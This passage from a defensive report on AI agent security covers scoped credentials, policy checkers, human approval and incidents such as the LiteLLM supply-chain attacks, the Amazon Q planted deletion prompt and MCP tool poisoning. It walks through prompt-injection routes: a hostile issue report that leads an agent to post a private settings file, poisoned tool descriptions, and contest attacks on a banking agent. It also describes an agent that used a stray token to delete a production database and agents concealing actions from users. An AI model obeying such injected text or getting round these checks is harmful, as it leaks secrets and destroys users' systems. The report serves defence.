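In the second, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the official MCP connector appeared to block this. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer attributes the problem to agents not retaining a company's rules between sessions. That may be part of the cause, but in the first case the agent wouldn't have needed a better memory if the GitLab token had been stored separately from the production passwords. In the second case, the company had restricted the connector but not the employee's account. Confluence accepted the token because that account could evidently read the pages, so the restriction applied to only one of several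 routes to them.

### One token or three

A credential's reach is everything that someone can read, change or destroy with it. An administrator at the booking company who wants the maintenance agent working by the afternoon might create a single token under their own account and put it in an environment variable. They could instead issue a separate token for each stage of the work.

| Credential | Can read | Can change or destroy | Valid |
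|---|---|---|---|
| One broad token | All repositories, all customer reports, pipeline logs | Any branch, the pipeline's scripts, any report, the staging system, the live website | Until somebody revokes it |
| Reading token | The website's repository, issue 412 | Nothing | While the agent investigates |
| Proposal token | The branch `fix-412` | That branch except for the pipeline's scripts; comments on issue 412 | While the agent edits |
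| Staging token | The status of one deployment | The staging system, with one tested version of the code | For one deployment |

With the broad token, a hostile report or a simple mistake can affect the payments code and the live website, which are unrelated to a wrong day in the calendar. The three narrow tokens, even combined, don't give access to either system.

The separation is weaker if all three tokens are in the container at once, because a script that can read one can read the others. It works best if the integration code obtains each token when its stage begins and keeps it outside the container. Then no credential that can change anything is available while the model is reading a stranger's text for the first time.

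Separate tokens still wouldn't stop the theft in issue 413. The reading token lets the agent read the settings file because the file is in the website's repository. The file's text stays in the conversation when the agent moves to the next stage, where the proposal token lets it post that text in a comment. Each token limits what the agent can do at one service, but neither service has a record of what the agent read at the other. The company could move the settings file out of the repository or have a person check comments before they appear.

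To find everything an agent can reach, the company has to follow credentials that lead to other credentials. It starts with what the agent's own tokens permit, adds every credential those tokens let the agent read and every program they let it start, then adds what these permit in turn, and continues until nothing new turns up. For example, the staging system may hold a password for the live booking database. Code from `fix-412` runs on that system, so the staging token would then also give access to the real bookings. A forgotten key in a file has the same effect. GitGuardian describes how a coding agent found an API token in an unrelated file before it deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in April 2026.

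### Scoped tokens and delegation

The service that receives a token enforces the token's limits. On each request, it checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for that service, and that its scopes cover the operation. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts such tokens with static API keys, which give broad access to an API and don't prove who is using them. The post recommends tokens that last no longer than the agent's task, because many agents exist only for minutes while their credentials remain valid.

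An ordinary access token works for anyone who presents it. The Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) standard ties the token to a private key held by the program that obtained it. The program uses the key to sign a proof for every request, and the service rejects the token without a matching proof. A thief who copies the token from a log therefore can't use it. A malicious script inside the agent's container may still succeed if it can access the private key or get its own requests signed.

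Scopes are often too coarse for a plan like the one in the table. For example, a scope that permits writing to a repository may not be able to restrict writes to the branch `fix-412`. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request permissions in that kind of detail. It also points to work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step. Both help only where the services involved support them.

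Even a credential with the narrowest scope lets the agent make a harmful change to the calendar code. A short lifetime mainly limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, and it doesn't prevent the harmful change because the agent needs only a moment to make it.

Delegation prevents a receptionist from reading the payments code through the agent. Under on-behalf-of authentication, the integration code exchanges the user's login for a new token that carries only the user's authority. The service then checks the request against the receptionist's permissions and refuses it. Goel lists a usable audit trail as a benefit, since the log can show whom the agent acted for. The drawbacks are that delegation requires more token infrastructure and that workflows stop when the user's permissions are too narrow.

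The on-behalf-of token does little about issue 413. The developer who asked for the fix is allowed to read the settings file and post comments, so the agent acting for the developer is too. The method also requires a user for the agent to act for. If a new issue starts the agent automatically, the only person involved is the customer who filed it, and the customer isn't allowed to edit code.

As a shortcut, some companies run an agent on a developer's own computer under the developer's account. A NIST post warns against this because the agent can then do everything the developer can, and the company can no longer prove which of them took a given action. The post recommends treating an agent as a separate entity with its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

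### Proxies that hold the credentials

The integration code can keep the token for `read_issue` away from the model, but keeping credentials away from it is harder when the model runs shell commands. A test script that contacts the cloud storage directly normally needs a credential, which is how keys end up in environment variables.

With a credential proxy, the script doesn't need to hold the key. It sends its request to the proxy, a separate program outside the container, which checks where the request is going, adds the credential and forwards it. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's reach with a dedicated secrets manager, a service that stores them and controls who gets them. But if the secrets manager sends the key to the agent on request, the key still ends up in the conversation or the container.

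Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own systems. One of them, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, runs the whole agent in a sandbox (an execution environment with enforced limits), restricts which file system paths the agent can use, and stores credentials where the agent can't directly access them. But the researchers found that someone could still register arbitrary tools or redirect a trusted tool to an untrusted implementation. After a redirect, the agent calls what appears to be the usual tool, but a different program runs.

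A proxy protects a key from theft better than from misuse, because the agent never holds the key but can still send requests that the proxy will sign. If the proxy checks only the address of the storage service, it will allow a request to delete every booking as well as a request to read one. It therefore has to check the operation and the object too, or attach a credential that doesn't permit the deletion. Responses can also contain secrets, for instance when a service prints its own configuration in an error message, so the proxy or the integration code has to remove them before the agent receives the response.

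### Authorisation between agents and connectors

The Model Context Protocol requires remote connectors to reject tokens issued for a different recipient. This prevents a malicious connector for an issue tracker, for example, from using the agent's token at the connector for a code repository. The requirement does not cover whether a particular tool call makes sense.

The check does not cover connectors that skip authorisation, which the protocol makes optional, or local connectors, which take credentials from their environment. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a count by Invariant Labs of more than 492 connectors in production that anyone could reach without authentication or encryption. Developers often write a local connector's credentials into its configuration file and then publish the file with their code. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public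 GitHub and verified that 2,117 were still valid.

Connectors can also request more information from the user during a task, using a feature called elicitation. A connector could use it to request a password. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

The account that a connector uses to log in to a service needs limits as well. Suppose the tracker connector accepts only tokens meant for it, but logs in to the tracker as an administrator. Anyone with a valid token can then do whatever the connector's tools allow an administrator to do, unless the connector checks each person's permissions itself.

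### Authorisation before each action

Tokens and proxies let a company control which services and operations an agent can use. Other systems check every tool call and its arguments before the integration code runs it. These checks don't depend on the model, so they still block a forbidden call when an injected instruction makes the model request it.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) uses attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on properties of the request and not just on a fixed role. A small client sits between the agent and its tools and needs about ten lines of extra code. It sends the details of each tool call to a central server, which evaluates the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and earlier events in the session. The server can apply fixed rules or refer the call to a language model or a person, and the client enforces the decision.

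The booking company could use the session history to enforce a rule that none of the tokens could express, denying every public comment once the agent has opened a private file in the same session. This would stop the theft in issue 413, but it would also stop the agent from telling the customer that the fault is fixed, unless someone approves the comment. The server depends on the client for its information, including the agent's role and trust level, so a tampered client could misreport them. Where the server asks a language model, an attacker can try to mislead that model as well. Luo and colleagues report no measurements of how many attacks AgentGuard stops or how many harmless calls it blocks.

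Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, decides by fixed rules alone. Each agent has a "passport", a signed list of the operations it may perform and their limits. In the paper's notation, the check is a function

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L),

where T is the tool call, P the passport, Π the set of policies, D the decision and L a signed log entry. For a call to `deploy_staging`, the check would run as follows:

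1. It denies the call if the passport is not active.
2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't list staging deployments.
3. It looks up the policy for deployments, and denies the call if there is none.
4. It denies the call if the company has not verified the agent's identity as strictly as the policy requires.
5. It compares the arguments with each rule, such as a list of permitted branches, and denies the call if any rule forbids it.
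6. If the passport requires approval, it refers the call to a person. Otherwise it allows the call.

The rules only compare values and test whether they appear in lists, so the check always finishes and gives the same answer for the same inputs. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds on a cloud service, excluding network time. The version Uchibeke tested doesn't yet implement the referral to a person in step 6.

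Uchibeke, whose company develops the system, tested it in a public contest in which participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make transfers. In the easiest tier, the policy allowed almost anything, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In the hardest tier, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

The zero success rate in the hardest tier is less impressive than it looks, because the paper describes that tier's policy as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so the agent couldn't have made a transfer for anyone. (Elsewhere the paper has this tier allowing transfers to listed recipients, which is inconsistent with that description.) The contest confirms that persuading the model doesn't change a fixed rule. It doesn't show that a policy loose enough for a bank's real customers would keep out fraudsters. Success rates for the three tiers in between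 might have shown whether it would, but the paper doesn't give them.

Uchibeke acknowledges that the check examines actions but not their content. It can confirm that `edit_file` names a permitted file, but not that the new code is harmless. The check also considers each call separately. If transfers up to $100 are allowed, an attacker can get $1,000 by requesting ten of them, unless the policy also limits the total. A planned version is meant to keep running totals.

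Checking tool calls leaves a larger gap with coding agents. Once the checker allows a `run_tests` call, the test script can read files and contact servers without making any further tool calls. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's guidance that an application can no longer observe what happens after it hands control to another program. Only the container's limits and the credentials inside it then restrict what the script can do, so a checker can't replace either.

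The agent must also be unable to alter the check. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An operating system avoids this by enforcing its rules in a separate, more privileged part that ordinary programs can't alter. If the maintenance agent's shell can edit the checker's configuration, a single permitted command could turn the checker off.

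### Human approval

The integration code pauses before a chosen tool call, shows it to a person and continues only if they agree. The person can notice problems that are hard to express as a rule, for instance that a repair to the calendar has no reason to touch the login page. Of the six kinds of defence that Goel compares, human approval gets a high rating for security, as does sandboxing, but it is the slowest and leaves the agent the least independence.

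Human approval stops working when people have to approve too much. NIST compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which someone with a stolen password sends the owner repeated confirmation requests until the owner taps "allow". An agent that constantly asks for permission trains its users to approve requests by habit, even without an attacker. Pirch and colleagues expect that malicious extensions for agents could exploit this habit.

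The booking company might therefore let the agent read code and run tests without asking, and require approval once, before it deploys to staging. At that point, the integration code should show the user the actual code changes, the exact tool call and the target system. The model's own summary is poor evidence, because successful attacks in Gray Swan's prompt injection competition usually had to make the agent conceal the harmful action from its user. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", where the user agrees to a set of actions in advance. These reduce the number of approval requests, but the user approves them before anyone knows what the agent will find.

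An approval also covers everything inside the approved operation. The six agencies' guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to write files. An insider asks it to apply a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A manager who glanced at the request and saw a routine update might well have approved it. Limiting the agent's write permission to the folders that the update needs would have protected the logs.

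### Official guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also warn against keys that never change or that several agents share, because an attacker who steals one can act as a trusted agent.

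According to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the document recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys and certificates. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that people should continue to approve high-impact actions. The agencies want organisations to treat all this as part of their ordinary security work, not as a separate discipline.

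The booking company's agent only partly fits this advice. Work on a separate branch and a staging system with invented bookings could count as low-risk. But source code is sensitive for many companies, and an agent that deployed to the live website, which handles real customers' data, would be hard to reconcile with the guidance.

In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for a project on adapting existing access control methods to agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST used the draft to ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to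 the announcement of a talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Galluzzo is due to present NIST's next steps in that talk on 10 November 2026.

For now, NIST advises companies to build on standards they already have, especially OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own identity. It considers it practical today to use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens meant for a single recipient. It is less confident about consumers, who often give an agent their password. The service then can't easily tell the agent from its user, and work on credentials that would tie an agent to a particular person is still early.

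## Compromised connectors, gateways and packages

Unlike prompt injection, an attack through the integration code doesn't depend on the model following injected text. The integration code writes the prompt, receives the reply, attaches the credentials and makes the calls, so it already handles the data and credentials an attacker would want. If one package in the maintenance agent's integration code is malicious, it can copy the OAuth token when the code attaches the token to a `read_issue` call. The model still behaves correctly during the theft, and the developer still gets a working calendar.

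Most defences against prompt injection don't help against compromised connectors, gateways or packages. Training a model to ignore hostile text has no effect on a malicious program that never calls the model. CaMeL keeps the plan apart from untrusted data, but it relies on an interpreter, which a malicious package running in the same process could tamper with.

The booking company also didn't write most of this code. Developers usually write a thin layer themselves and download the rest as packages from public registries. Those packages may require further packages, called transitive dependencies, and a company may run dozens of these without knowing their names.

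### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs a single interface to many model providers. Companies can build it into an agent or run it separately as a gateway. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software. They gained the access to do this through Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that many build pipelines run to look for known security flaws.

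1. In late February, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and extracted a privileged access token.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials, but not all at the same moment. As the company explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the attackers could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.
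3. On 19 March, the attackers released a malicious version of the scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a movable label, so pipelines that asked for a familiar version received new code. The real scan still ran after the theft, and its output looked normal.
4. LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy without fixing its version. The compromised scanner could read the pipeline's environment variables, which included a long-lived token for publishing on PyPI.
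5. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. The project's public source code never contained the malware.
6. On machines that ran it, the malware collected cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and environment variables, and sent them to the attackers in encrypted form.

The malware contains a label naming TeamPCP, a criminal group, as its author. Aqua Security considers this plausible but notes that the label could be a false flag.

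LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer name three causes on their own side in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026): all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, that environment permanently held the publishing credentials, and the scanner's version was not pinned. They present step 4 as their current understanding, not as proven. If they are right about it, this was the ambient authority problem in a build pipeline, because the scanner inherited a publishing token it did not need. Trend Micro (2026) considers scanners especially dangerous when compromised because they need broad read access to work.

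The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. On Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers together), the malware also tried to read every stored secret and install a backdoor on each machine.

The research company FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the package arrived as a transitive dependency of an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor. The malware started a new Python process, which started the malware again, and this repeated until the machine crashed. This loop was a bug in the malware, and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

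### Duration and scale

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. The first user report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, when the versions would already have been unavailable by LiteLLM's and FutureSearch's figures.

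PyPI's figure seems the best supported, because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine, and its numbers are consistent. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads come to about 46% of that, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations take the newest version. At the same rate, there would have been only about 78,000 installations of all versions in 46 minutes, fewer than PyPI's figure for the malicious ones alone. FutureSearch's count could still be right for the first 46 minutes.

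Neither account explains the discrepancy. The maintainers advise users to check anything installed up to 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the files. That is the safer cutoff for searching old build logs.

The number of affected machines is less certain than the number of downloads. A build pipeline may download a package on every run, so a single company can account for hundreds of downloads. But a company's internal package mirror may download a release once and pass it on to many machines. About 31% of the downloads that FutureSearch counted were of version 1.82.7, which did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway module.

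In August, the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of the stolen data. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) counts 433,909 files, including 118,829 sets of data taken from build machines. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked the data to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, gave a figure of more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that CloudSEK's totals are not a count of victims. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* gives a figure of 434,000 exposed pipelines, which is probably a misreading of the number of files in the archive.

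The figure of roughly 2,500 organisations may be too high or too low. Hudson Rock found that an email address in the data can point to the wrong company, such as SiriusXM when the breach was at its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other records contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owners, so, as GitGuardian points out, nobody can warn them.

### Why a gateway concentrates risk

Suppose the booking company uses models from three providers and sends all requests through a gateway. The gateway holds three paid keys, and the prompts that pass through it contain the company's source code. Someone who compromises the gateway gets the keys and the code without breaking into any of the providers.

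Ordinary faults can have similar effects without an attacker. LiteLLM (2026) describes a fault from March 2026 in which the gateway logged a request's headers, including API keys in plain text, if a filter added by a customer returned the complete request. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the company's monitoring data could read the keys.

A gateway is still useful because it keeps provider keys away from the agents, as a credential proxy does. If ten agents each hold a copy of the keys, an attacker has ten places to steal them from, and a hostile issue report might lead any of the ten to reveal one. Moving the keys to a gateway is worthwhile if the company protects the gateway better than it would have protected ten agents, but not if the gateway is a package that automatically installs its newest version on a machine with many other credentials.

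### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, the maintainers rebuilt their release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections, including signed container images, short-lived publishing credentials and a release account tied to one office laptop. On 21 October 2026, the rebuilt process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

On 27 May, someone accidentally exposed an administrative key in a file committed to a public repository. The team deleted the file about three hours later but never revoked the key. The key gave access to an experimental platform for running agents, which used a GitHub token to propose code changes. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), this token belonged to an owner of the whole GitHub organisation and was not restricted to particular repositories, so the platform had much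 more access than it needed to propose changes.

On 10 October, the attacker used the key to take this token, and then used it to steal two more engineers' tokens. The release safeguard might still have stopped the attack, but the team had relaxed it at the start of the week of 21 October so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker used the owner's token to switch off protection on the release branch and had the pipeline build from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The attacker then used a second engineer's token to give the approval. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used a third account to delete the pipeline's records.

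The malicious package was on PyPI for under two hours and, according to the security company Wiz, was downloaded about 49,000 times. The images were available for about two and a half hours under several tags, including `latest`. The malware also queried the database where a LiteLLM gateway stores its provider keys.

Early reports suggested the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability and found the tokens in logs. The maintainers later said some of their first updates were inaccurate or incomplete, and the explanation involving the unrevoked key replaced them.

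### Amazon Q and Salesloft Drift

The LiteLLM malware ran without a language model. In July 2025, an attacker targeted Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, with both compromised software and prompt injection. AWS traced the breach to an overly permissive GitHub token in the project's build configuration. The attacker used the token to add code to the assistant's public repository, and AWS's release process included that code in version 1.84.0 of the assistant's extension for the editor Visual Studio Code.

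The code contained a prompt instructing an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The agent would have used the user's own AWS credentials, so the attacker didn't have to steal any. AWS said that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that no customer resources were affected. It withdrew the version and published a clean one. The release process had already delivered the prompt to customers as part of an official product, and they escaped harm because of the attacker's mistake.

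Attackers who compromise a hosted integration can reach its customers' data without installing malicious software on the customers' machines. Drift, Salesloft's chat assistant for company websites, could connect to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each customer authorised the connection once, and Drift held the resulting OAuth token. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 companies, according to Google's threat researchers.

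Salesforce accepted the tokens as those of a known integration, so the attackers didn't need a password or a second login factor at any of these companies. According to Google, they then searched the exported records for AWS keys and passwords, which could give access to further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. If the booking company uses a tracker connector that an outside firm hosts for many customers, it depends on that firm's security in the same way. It can narrow its own token's scopes and watch for unusual exports, but it can't prevent a break-in at the firm.

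### Connectors that mislead the model

Like any package, a connector can contain code that steals data. It can also influence the model through the text it supplies. Attackers have three main routes.

An attacker can publish a lookalike, a connector with the name of a well-known service. In September 2025, Koi Security reported on an npm package called postmark-mcp, which presented itself as a connector for the email service Postmark. The first 15 versions worked properly, so even a developer who tested one of them thoroughly would have found nothing wrong. The package's author then added a line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

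Attackers can also use a misleading tool description, which reaches the model as part of its input. Invariant Labs named this tool poisoning in 2025. Suppose the booking company adds a connector for public holidays. Its description might list the project's settings file as a required argument, and a model that follows the description will send the file. The description may also include false instructions about other tools, for example that all comments for the issue tracker must go through the holiday connector.

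This resembles the hostile paragraph in issue 413, but the attacker has two advantages. The description appears in every conversation where the tool is available, even if nobody asks about holidays. It also arrives as part of the agent's configuration, where instructions are more common. A user who approves the connector may see only the tool's name and a short summary.

The third route is to change the tool after approval. The agent's software gets the list of tools from the connector, which can return a harmless description during the review and a different one later. The operator of a remote connector can also change what the tool does without changing its description, so the company has no new file to inspect.

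Such connectors are hard to count in public registries. A scanner that searches for commands will flag many harmless tool descriptions, because they often need to tell a model to call one tool before another. Stricter matching would avoid these false alarms but miss politely worded attacks. A scan on a single day also can't find a tool that turns malicious later, so a low count would be weak evidence that lookalikes such as postmark-mcp are rare.

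### Intermediaries that resell or route model access

Some companies buy model access from a reseller, perhaps because it costs less or the provider doesn't serve their country. Others use a routing service that chooses a model for each request. In both cases, encryption protects the text on its way to and from the intermediary, but the intermediary itself can read and change it.

For the maintenance agent, altered replies are worse than copied ones. The model might correctly output a tool call to install a date-handling package, and the intermediary could change the package's name to that of a malicious lookalike. The integration code receives a well-formed tool call and runs it. Making the model more resistant to attacks doesn't help, because the intermediary changes the reply after the model has generated it. The provider's records would show the original call, but a company that buys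 through a reseller usually can't see them.

Customers may not notice when an intermediary changes their requests or the replies, even if nobody hides the changes. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM rearranged requests from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on their way to Amazon's model service. This broke the provider's caching, and some teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers remained correct, and LiteLLM describes the cache misses and the bill as the only symptoms. A dishonest intermediary could make changes that are much harder to notice, by altering one reply in ten thousand or only replies to agents that run without human approval. A few test requests therefore can't establish that an intermediary is honest.

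A provider could sign its replies so that the integration code could detect changes, but many gateways translate replies into another provider's format, and even a legitimate translation would invalidate a signature over the original text. The simplest remedy is to connect directly to the provider. Where that isn't possible, authorisation checks with fixed rules still work, because they examine the tool call no matter who wrote it. They may miss a lookalike package if the agent has general permission to install packages.

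### Defences and their limits

A company can pin its packages, which means installing only the exact versions it has chosen. PyPI recommends a lock file that lists every package with a checksum, a short value computed from the package file's contents, so that the installer rejects a substituted file. In March, the official LiteLLM image was unaffected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

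Many developers accept a wide range of versions for the packages they depend on. FutureSearch searched a public dataset for every PyPI package that lists LiteLLM as a dependency and found that 2,054 of 2,337 (88%) accepted a malicious version. The count covers only direct dependencies, so it understates how many packages could have brought the malware in. It also doesn't show how many did, because a lock file protects a build even if the package's stated range is wide. The lock file doesn't protect other people who install the package from the registry.

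Pinning a dependency also requires a reference that nobody can move. Pipelines that had pinned Trivy's component to a version tag still got the malware when the attackers moved the tag. Aqua Security recommends pinning to a commit hash instead, which identifies one exact state of the code. The company adds that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the compromised tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after the change.

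PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. This would have blocked the malicious PyPI packages in both March and October. Waiting would also delay urgent security fixes, so common update tools exempt those by default. Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. In March, an engineer found it because the newest release had crashed a machine. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on the researchers who scan new releases for PyPI.

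Publishers can avoid permanent tokens by using PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives a named build pipeline a short-lived credential for each release. FutureSearch says this would have prevented the March attack. It would probably have stopped the direct upload with a stolen token, but the attackers also had code running inside the pipeline and might have misused a short-lived credential there. Datadog Security Labs (2026) lists the abuse of such credentials among the techniques in TeamPCP's later malware. TeamPCP also added signed statements of origin to its releases.

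| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pins an older version | Blocks the malware | Blocks the malware |
| Customer waits three days | Blocks the malware | Blocks the PyPI package; images need their own rule |
| Trusted Publishers | Not in use; would have stopped the direct upload | In use; the attacker controlled the authorised pipeline |
| Signed images | Not in use; official images were unaffected | In use; the pipeline signed the malicious images |
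| Approval by a second engineer | A direct upload would have bypassed it | In use; the attacker had both engineers' tokens |

A signature confirms which key or pipeline produced a file, so it exposes forgeries made elsewhere, but it can't show that the code is harmless. In October, checking the image's signature would have falsely reassured customers, while those who had pinned an older version were unaffected.

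An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, helps after a compromise but doesn't block one. The booking company could use it to check within minutes whether any machine ran LiteLLM 1.82.8. The inventory has to include transitive dependencies and the plugins on developers' laptops, since FutureSearch got the package through both. GitGuardian, which sells products for this purpose, recommends a similar inventory of credentials. A company that knows which credentials were on an affected machine can revoke them all without waiting for a warning.

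Before approving a connector, the company can read its full tool descriptions and store a checksum of each. If a description changes, the integration code disables the tool until someone approves the new text. This catches malicious edits made after approval, but it also requires a new review whenever a developer corrects a typing error. If reviews become frequent, staff may approve changes by habit. The checksum also doesn't cover a remote connector's code, which its operator can change at any time. The company can only limit what such a connector receives. For example, it can give the holiday connector no credentials and block any call to it that contains more than a country and a year.

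## Theft of access to hosted models

The LiteLLM malware took every kind of credential it could find, but some thieves mainly want model keys. Large models are expensive to run, and anyone with a valid key can use one at the key owner's expense. A thief can use this access or sell it without breaking into anything else.

The owner may also be blamed, because the provider's records link every request to the owner's account. In 2024 the security company Permiso left one of its AWS keys on GitHub as bait. According to Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024), someone used the key to run a sexual role-play chat service on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful requests in two days, and a small share of the chats involved child sexual abuse.

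Permiso could read the chats only because it had switched on full logging. The default logs left out prompts and replies, and none of the real victims Permiso had investigated had changed this setting. These victims couldn't see what the attackers had done with their accounts, so they would have had trouble answering a complaint about it.

A company that has never bought model access can still be billed for an attacker's use of models. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion, reported by Google, in which an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account and then turned on AI services there.

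### The METR incident

METR is a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, often before their release. On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its model keys in March.

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal machine rented from AWS and managing them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet behind a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded" (written by a language model from plain-language requests), and it had a flaw that silently disabled the login. It failed open, admitting everyone when the login check broke, instead of failing closed and admitting nobody.

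The dashboard stayed open for several days. The attacker found it, got an agent's model key by asking the agent for it, and set up lasting access to the machine. At the booking company, only developers can type into the agent's chat window, but that protection depends on a working login.

Over three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000. The model developer, which METR doesn't name, had provided the credits free, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the sum as a commercial value, not a direct financial loss.

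The damage was limited because METR separates its credentials by sensitivity, and this researcher had none for unreleased models or for models without their usual safeguards. The stolen key worked only for models that anyone can buy access to. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond that key.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing the theft sooner. Its evaluations normally use large volumes of tokens, so heavy use didn't look suspicious. Its staff were also used to rate-limit errors, which a provider returns when a customer sends too many requests in a short time, and many of these errors were unrelated to high usage. Not all users of METR's internal dashboard could see data on these refused requests. Because the credits were free, METR received no bill that might have alarmed someone, and that type of key couldn't be given a spending limit at the time.

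METR's legitimate projects can also be expensive. METR (2026) estimated that it used about $400,000 in free credits for a later investigation of an incident at OpenAI.

### Spending limits and the size of the loss

Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 is about $28,600 a day. METR doesn't publish daily figures, so the real pattern may have been uneven. If a thief spends r dollars a day, the key has a daily cap of c dollars, and the owner revokes it after d days, the loss is

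d × min(r, c),

ignoring the owner's own use of the key. A cap of $5,000 a day, chosen only for illustration, gives these results:

| Case | Days until revoked | Theft per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, as at METR | 21 | $28,600 | $600,000 |
| Cap of $5,000 a day | 21 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
| No cap, detection after one day | 1 | $28,600 | $28,600 |
| Cap and detection after one day | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

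Detection after one day saves more than the cap does, but the cap works even if nobody notices the theft. The period of the cap also matters. A limit of $150,000 a month averages $5,000 a day, but this thief would have used it up in just over five days and could have started again the next month.

Because all of METR's projects shared one key, a daily cap low enough to limit the theft could also have stopped METR's own research. Under a cap of $5,000 a day, the $400,000 investigation would have taken 80 days. To finish it in two weeks, METR would have needed a cap of about $28,600 a day, the same as the thief's average daily spending.

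Separate keys avoid this conflict. One researcher's dashboard might need only $300 a day, and capping its key at that amount would limit the loss from a three-week theft to $6,300. Where a provider offers no caps, an organisation could send requests through its own gateway and track spending there, but it would have to protect the gateway as well. Caps also let a thief stop the owner's agent by using up the allowance.

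### The market for stolen access

Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that the underground market for AI accounts had grown during the year. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, they saw more buyers and sellers, and the average advertised price per account more than doubled. If prices rose while more sellers entered the market, demand probably grew faster than supply. But these are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less.

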